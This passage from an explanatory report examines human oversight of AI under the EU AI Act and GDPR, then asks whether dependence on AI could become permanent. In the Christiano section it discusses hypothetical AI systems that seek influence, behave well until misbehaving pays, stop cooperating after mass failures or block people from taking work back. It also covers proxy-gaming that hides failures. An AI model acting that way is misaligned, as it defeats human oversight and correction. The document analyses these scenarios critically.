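The European Parliament also warned, in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that people who place too much confidence in AI miss chances to gain experience. The final Act's explanatory recitals do not repeat the warning, and Article 14 does not require anyone to keep overseers in practice.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person, like a second AI reviewer, adds less than we might hope, because both people look at the same pictures and know that the system found a match. EU or national law can waive the rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, which are probably the main uses of the technology.

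### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

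Suspending use means losing the service, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the deployer to have any fallback capacity.

Cabral (2025) argues that an overseer needs specialised knowledge of the specific system, beyond the general understanding that other staff should have. This seems right, but Article 26 does not define competence or require anyone to test it. It also does not mention automation bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and training.

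It would also be hard to prove that an overseer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision is rarely enough, since careful people also make mistakes. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and the records. If a clerk had approved 400 applications in an hour, or one every nine seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude from the logs that the clerk had not read them.

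People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably think nothing had gone wrong. EU discrimination law does not settle the question with a fixed percentage.

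### The weaker duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act covers far more people because it applies to all providers and deployers of AI systems, including employers whose staff use an ordinary chatbot at work. The old version, given on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". This meant enough skill and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

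The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

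The change may make less difference in practice than the wording suggests. AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, had already told employers that the old version did not require them to measure their employees' knowledge. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the new version requires no certificate or standard course. It still advises organisations to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty of care.

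### What applies in December 2026

The duties to overseers of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, but did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26. The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

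| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In force since February 2, 2025, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit (Articles 14 and 26) | Starts on December 2, 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | Starts on August 2, 2028 |
| Limits on fully automated decisions about people (Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation) | In force since May 25, 2018 |

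A European company has to support its staff's AI literacy today, but the AI Act does not yet require it to appoint a competent overseer for software that rejects job applicants. Even after the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, they will generally cover systems already on the market only if the design of those systems changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make their older systems comply. Because companies update AI products often, the scope of the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

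### When a person's approval does not count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

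Regulators do not accept that a decision stops being "solely" automated because an employee clicks "approve". According to the World Economic Forum article, they require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. An employee who sees only the system's score has no basis for disagreeing with it, even with the authority to do so.

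The leading ruling concerns SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

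According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also worried about a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as the decision-maker. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but applicants would have had to ask the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

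Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank might train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the credit score, but if they nearly always follow the score, it may still count as the decision.

The ruling leaves open how to tell whether a loan officer is drawing strongly on a score. An officer who reads each file and nearly always agrees with a reliable score is presumably not doing so, but may overrule it no more often than a colleague who reads nothing. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each officer saw and how long they took, or what they did when the score was wrong.

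### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its recommendations worse when they intervene. Second, the policies give officials and the public false confidence. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the promise that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

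The experiments described earlier mostly support the first point, though "cannot" is a little strong. Doctors who catch a third of faulty drafts are a poor safeguard, but they prevent some harm. Evidence for the second point is harder to find, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if nobody had promised to supervise it. Still, such a promise must sometimes change the decision, or agencies would have less reason to make it so often.

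Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would be a big improvement for decisions about prison or welfare benefits. It could be too demanding for a small town that wants software to sort pothole complaints, since a proper experiment needs many cases and staff time. The test should also compare the new arrangement with the old one, because officials working alone make mistakes too, and an imperfectly supervised algorithm may still lead to better decisions than theirs.

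### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system, and the system's reputation survives. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their task.

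A 2018 crash in Arizona fits this pattern fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

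The driver was clearly at fault for watching a phone. But Uber had asked one person to monitor, alone, a car that seldom needed help, and decades of research had shown that people do this badly. American accident investigators also criticised the company for failing to guard against such inattention. A lawyer whom a court punishes for citing invented cases has much less excuse, because the lawyer could have looked the cases up in seconds.

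Article 26 gives overseers some protection against unfair blame by requiring that they have authority and support. If an employer gives a clerk nine seconds per application, the clerk can point to that duty when something goes wrong. Doing so will help only if courts take "support" to include enough time.

### In defence of a named person

Oversight rules can be useful even if overseers miss most errors, because other people find errors too. An applicant who has been refused a loan knows their own income and may see that the bank has the wrong figure. They then need somebody who can look at the file and change the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, where a contract or consent allows an automated decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

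Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such a person. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated calculation, which was simple arithmetic rather than AI, to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in welfare payments. The calculation spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for people with irregular work, and the government removed most of the checks that staff had previously done. Recipients complained, and some employees saw the problem and warned their superiors, but none of them had the power to stop the scheme, and it carried on for years.

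This is a good reason to give a named person the power to stop a system and reverse its decisions, but a weaker reason to rely on that person to spot errors unprompted. Appeals also correct only the errors that someone notices and wants corrected. People don't appeal when they get a loan they should have been refused, and a job applicant may never learn that the software misread their CV.

### Checking attendance and checking skill

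Canada's rules for its federal government are more specific than the AI Act about which decisions need human involvement. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorted decisions into four levels by their likely impact. At the top two levels, a human had to make the final decision. Training requirements also became stricter with each level, and at the highest level agencies had to provide recurring courses and have a way to verify that staff had completed them. These training rules go further than Article 26, but verifying that officials completed a course does not test whether they can recognise a wrong recommendation.

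EU aviation rules require airlines to check their pilots' skills directly. Every six months, each pilot must pass a proficiency check, usually in a simulator, that covers normal, abnormal and emergency procedures, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. A pilot who does not pass cannot carry passengers again until they do.

The same approach would be harder to apply to AI. An engine can fail on any airliner, and examiners broadly agree on how the pilot should respond. Overseers of AI may be checking anything from loan applications to medical notes, and each task needs a different test. But a bank that handles thousands of similar applications could build a test quite cheaply from errors its system has already made.

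### Appointing an overseer and showing that oversight works

Suppose two banks each use AI to assess 10,000 loan applications, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers at the first bank catch 80% of the 500 errors and let 100 through, while reviewers at the second catch 10% and let 450 through. Both banks could probably satisfy Article 26 if their reviewers have taken the same course and have the same power to override the system. Neither bank will know what share of errors its reviewers catch unless someone plants errors or carefully rechecks a sample of decisions.

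The World Economic Forum article suggests that the law should require overseers to show that they can override the system. This would be better than only requiring them to be present, but a person may know how to override a decision and still not recognise which decisions are wrong. A stronger rule would require deployers to report how many errors their overseers catch and how often they raise false alarms.

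The EU could move in this direction without amending the Act. Companies that follow its official technical standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements, and most standards are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard on human oversight could also require providers to test whether people using their system catch its errors. As things stand, a deployer will be able to show in December 2027 which overseers it appointed and what training they had, without knowing how many errors they miss.

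## Whether dependence on AI could become permanent

People have recovered from every loss of AI so far, usually within hours. In a more pessimistic version of the argument, dependence will eventually become impossible to undo, leaving society with systems it cannot fix but still needs.

Permanent dependence is not always bad. Almost nobody wants to go back to life without electricity, and few people regard depending on it as a catastrophe. Dependence on AI would be a catastrophe if something went badly wrong and people could no longer correct it. Correcting a problem doesn't have to mean giving up AI. For example, a hospital with a faulty system could replace it with a better one, or keep it and train staff to check it.

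### Forster and enfeeblement

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) describes how they respond when it begins to fail. Vashti, who lectures on music, complains that the music has become imperfect. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus tells her and others only that it will forward their complaints in turn. People grow used to smelly bath water and bad poetry. Later the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and eventually the Machine stops and the people underground die.

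The Machine in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" makes mistakes but has no aims of its own. Nobody can repair it because each worker knows only one part, and in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". People notice the faults, so the failure is not silent, but they have lost the ability to do anything about them and after a while they stop trying. Even so, humanity does not die out, because a few exiles survive on the surface.

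Modern writers call this kind of decline enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimates that about 100 billion people have spent a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilization could continue. Every generation has had to learn the knowledge again because books can store it but people have to apply it. If machines can do both, people have less practical reason to learn it, and Russell thinks the decline would be very hard to reverse.

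Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika also point to competition as a cause of dependence in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In their account, organizations hand control to AI to keep up with one another, and people who lose their jobs struggle to return to their industries, so they have little incentive to gain skills.

Dependence on AI could enfeeble people even if the AI had no aims and made no mistakes, and a better system would do so sooner. But people also learn things they have no practical need for. Chess is still extremely popular, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. This is some reassurance, but few people would learn skills such as tax accounting without a practical need.

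### Christiano's two routes

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control.

In one scenario, society uses AI to pursue what it can measure. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first, policing improves. Eventually the easiest way to improve the figures is to hide failures and suppress complaints. Companies do something similar with profits. Many people sense that something is wrong, but the figures look good and the systems have become too complex for anyone to correct. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

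This route to permanent dependence requires AI that is very good at meeting a target, but the AI need not seek power. It also differs from hallucination, because the system achieves what its owner measures.

The other route requires AI with aims of its own. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has reason to perform well because people will then use it more. Such systems would behave well until misbehaving served their aims better. A war or a cyberattack might then cause many automated systems to fail at once. If people could no longer recover from failures on that scale, the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate. Survivors of an ordinary collapse can rebuild, but here they would face capable systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking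 systems.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

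If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people much less, even if each AI system follows its instructions. In the milder outcome, people get richer but have less say over what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could backfire, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison has some force, but Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it was one before it found the oil.

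*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems rather than one, which fits Kulveit's account well. But Kulveit's account requires systems good enough to replace people at almost everything, and the harm comes from their success rather than from their mistakes. Evidence that chatbots invent facts, or that users don't notice when they do, therefore does little to support that account.

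### How going back becomes more expensive

Dependence on AI could deepen in four steps. Competition rewards firms that hand work to AI. Firms then cut their capacity to work without AI, because it costs money every year and they seldom use it. Skilled people retire, and firms don't replace them. Going back then costs more each year.

It can be rational for a firm to cut staff who can work without AI, even when this is bad for society. Suppose keeping them costs $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a long AI outage that would cost the firm $150 million without them. The expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so the firm expects to save money by letting them go. But if the outage would also cost its customers $100 million, the total expected loss is $2.5 million a year, and society would be better off if the firm kept the staff.

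If the annual chance of a long outage is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none occurs in 20 years, so a manager who cuts the fallback will usually look right. A firm that kept its fallback might do very well in a long outage, but it has to survive until one happens.

The loss of skilled people would be slow at first. If the profession of 2,500 experts described earlier stopped hiring beginners, it would still have 2,500 experts after ten years, 1,500 after 20 and none after 35. Resuming hiring in year 20 would be expensive but straightforward, because plenty of experts would still be available to teach.

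People's skills could begin to decline before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in learning it.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that skills and old ways of working do not come back by themselves when an organization withdraws an AI system. This is plausible, but neither of the paper's two main cases shows lost skill. In the first, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool because it marked down women's applications, and Frimpong admits that any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is an inference. The second is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The lasting harm to those families is well documented, but it doesn't show that officials forgot how to assess a claim. The case of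 the Finnish accountants who lost their software is better evidence of lost skill, but they relearned the work.

### When expensive becomes impossible

None of these steps makes going back impossible, even when the last expert has retired. The United States once lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The first new batches were faulty. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity the original workers didn't know about. They did recover the ability to make Fogbank, but it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

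A planned return would also be much easier than a sudden one. A country that decided it relied too heavily on AI could keep the systems running while people retrained, and use AI to teach them.

Sudden loss is more dangerous because people may not have time to recover. Suppose a country's food deliveries depend on AI, its shops hold one week of food, and people would need a month to start organizing deliveries by hand. If every AI system failed at once, they couldn't switch in time, however much money they spent. So fallible AI could, in principle, cause an irreversible disaster without having any aims. But this would happen only if even the weaker models that people run on their own computers failed, and only in an essential service with no crude manual substitute. The outages of 2026 came nowhere near this, and none of these writers identifies a service that is already this vulnerable.

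In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described two obstacles to taking work back from AI. First, there may be no comparably efficient way to do the work, which makes opting out a hard coordination problem. Second, the AI systems may be powerful enough to stop people from trying. The second obstacle could make reversal impossible rather than just difficult, but only if the systems oppose it.

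In the 2019 post, Christiano writes that society "eventually" reaches the point where it could not recover from a correlated failure. He describes how this might happen, but gives no evidence that it must and no estimate of when. He also mentions a way out, a large-scale effort to rely less on fragile machines, but says only that this might be very expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues see the automation of police and armies as the crucial step. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on them has to take this into account. A government with obedient machines would not have to, and could perhaps stop a protest before it began. The people in power could then use AI to make the dependence practically impossible to reverse, even if no AI had aims of its own. This is a serious possibility, but the danger comes more from concentrated power than from lost skill,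 since a population that had kept every skill could still lose to such a government.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline include the forces that make dependence worse but leave out resistance to them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a worldwide and permanent loss of influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that hold back lose out to their competitors, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance could also be destructive. Still, a forecast that billions of people will lose their influence with hardly anyone fighting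 back needs more support than it has.

Jedlička's example of technological lock-in, the width of railway tracks, is also evidence that lock-in can be reversed. Once a railway has tracks and trains of one width, changing them is expensive. Yet in 1886 railways across the American South changed the width of more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days by moving one rail. They could do this because they had agreed on a date and prepared for months.

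Carl Shulman also argued, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, that states between recovery and complete loss of control are unstable. If people still had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to fix the remaining problems, and if they had lost the power to reverse the situation, they would go on to lose nearly everything. This makes a mild but permanent dependence seem less likely, though it assumes that people who can fix the problem will agree that there is one.

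### Electricity and supply chains

Societies already depend on systems that hardly anyone could replace. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power across almost the entire mainland, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. They could do this because some power stations can start without electricity from the grid, and operators plan and practise for blackouts. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone must keep a skill for society to be safe, since a small group that practises regularly may be enough.

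Supply chains are a less reassuring example of dependence. When computer chips ran short in 2021, carmakers built millions fewer cars than they had planned. People adapted, but it took a couple of years.

Many people miss AI's wrong answers, so its failures are harder to manage than power cuts, which everybody notices. The people who repair AI may also depend on it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company's engineers would probably want its help to repair a serious fault in Claude. This resembles Forster's Mending Apparatus, which itself needed repair. The engineers could use an older version or a competitor's model, though, so they would be stuck only if those had also failed or had the same fault. AI companies could follow the power industry's example by keeping some engineers who regularly practise restoring the service without AI.

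### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but organizations take a long time to build products around them, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

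They also doubt that competition favours firms that give up control of their AI, since a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. They expect a growing share of human work to be directing and supervising AI. Because nobody can predict every failure, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm.

Programmers have adopted AI much faster than the forecast suggests, but the forecast looks more accurate in medicine, since few American doctors use AI to assist with diagnosis. The argument about costly mistakes works when the firm pays for the mistakes, but often somebody else pays for them.

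Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to prepare. Enfeeblement is gradual, and a profession may find it easier to ignore losing a few experts each year than losing them all at once. There is little disagreement about what to do, though. People who fear permanent dependence and people who consider AI a normal technology should both want working fallbacks.

### Tools as part of the mind

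Some philosophers would question whether people lose anything by thinking with a tool. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. On this view, testing people without their AI is a bit like testing Otto without his notebook, and a low score doesn't show that they think badly in ordinary life.

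This is a fair point about such tests, but it does not make the dependence safe. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, can easily find things in it, and automatically trusts what he reads there. They also suggest that he must have consciously accepted the information earlier. A legal precedent invented by a chatbot fails this condition, because the user has never seen it. Otto can reasonably trust notes he wrote himself, but automatically trusting a chatbot lets its mistakes go unnoticed.

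The theory also implies that losing service is more serious, since taking away Otto's notebook would injure him, not just inconvenience him. If AI becomes part of people's minds in the same way, they have more reason to want a backup and a supplier who cannot withdraw the service without notice.

### When AI rarely fails

If AI becomes reliable enough, people may not need to be able to take over. Lifts once had human operators, and few people now worry that the skill has disappeared. Modern lifts rarely fail dangerously. When one breaks down, it normally stops, the passengers notice, and a technician comes.

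A rare failure can do more damage when nobody has practised handling it. Suppose a firm's AI system fails once in ten years, and practised staff limit the damage to $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. A better system fails once in a hundred years, but by then the staff have forgotten what to do, and the damage is $20 million. The expected loss has doubled to $200,000 a year, even though the system is ten times more reliable. With practised staff it would have fallen to $10,000, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $190,000 a year for practice.

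Different numbers could easily reverse this conclusion. If unpractised staff made the damage only five times worse, the better system would halve the expected loss even without practice, and practice would be worth at most $40,000 a year. The case for keeping a skill therefore depends on how much worse a failure gets without it, so it is strong for an intensive care unit and weak for an office where work can wait a few days.

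### How experts rank overreliance

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

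For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, and 111 of the experts claimed expertise in it. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest. False or misleading information from AI ranked fifth, so the experts were more worried about AI's errors than about people's reliance on AI.

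When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance rose to eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked risks familiar from outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. Both seem likely. The harm from a slow loss of judgement is harder to count than deaths from a weapon.

The experts ranked overreliance low among the 24 risks, but they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. That seems high for overreliance. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed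 the survey. Most of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The category also fits the argument about permanent dependence poorly, because it includes emotional attachment to chatbots and unsafe use in medical emergencies. A separate category, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people who hand over key decisions and become "cognitively enfeebled". One expert wrote that overreliance becomes "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized", which is a weaker claim than saying it becomes permanent.

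Experts may also rank overreliance low because few of their colleagues study it. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading technical AI conferences and found none on deskilling. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned any threat to people's thinking or mental health. Medical and psychology journals publish more on the subject, so the counts are low partly because of where they looked.

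The ranking's biggest limit is its five-year horizon. In the profession that stops hiring beginners, the number of experts would not have fallen after five years, so even a perfect forecast for 2030 would not show the later loss.
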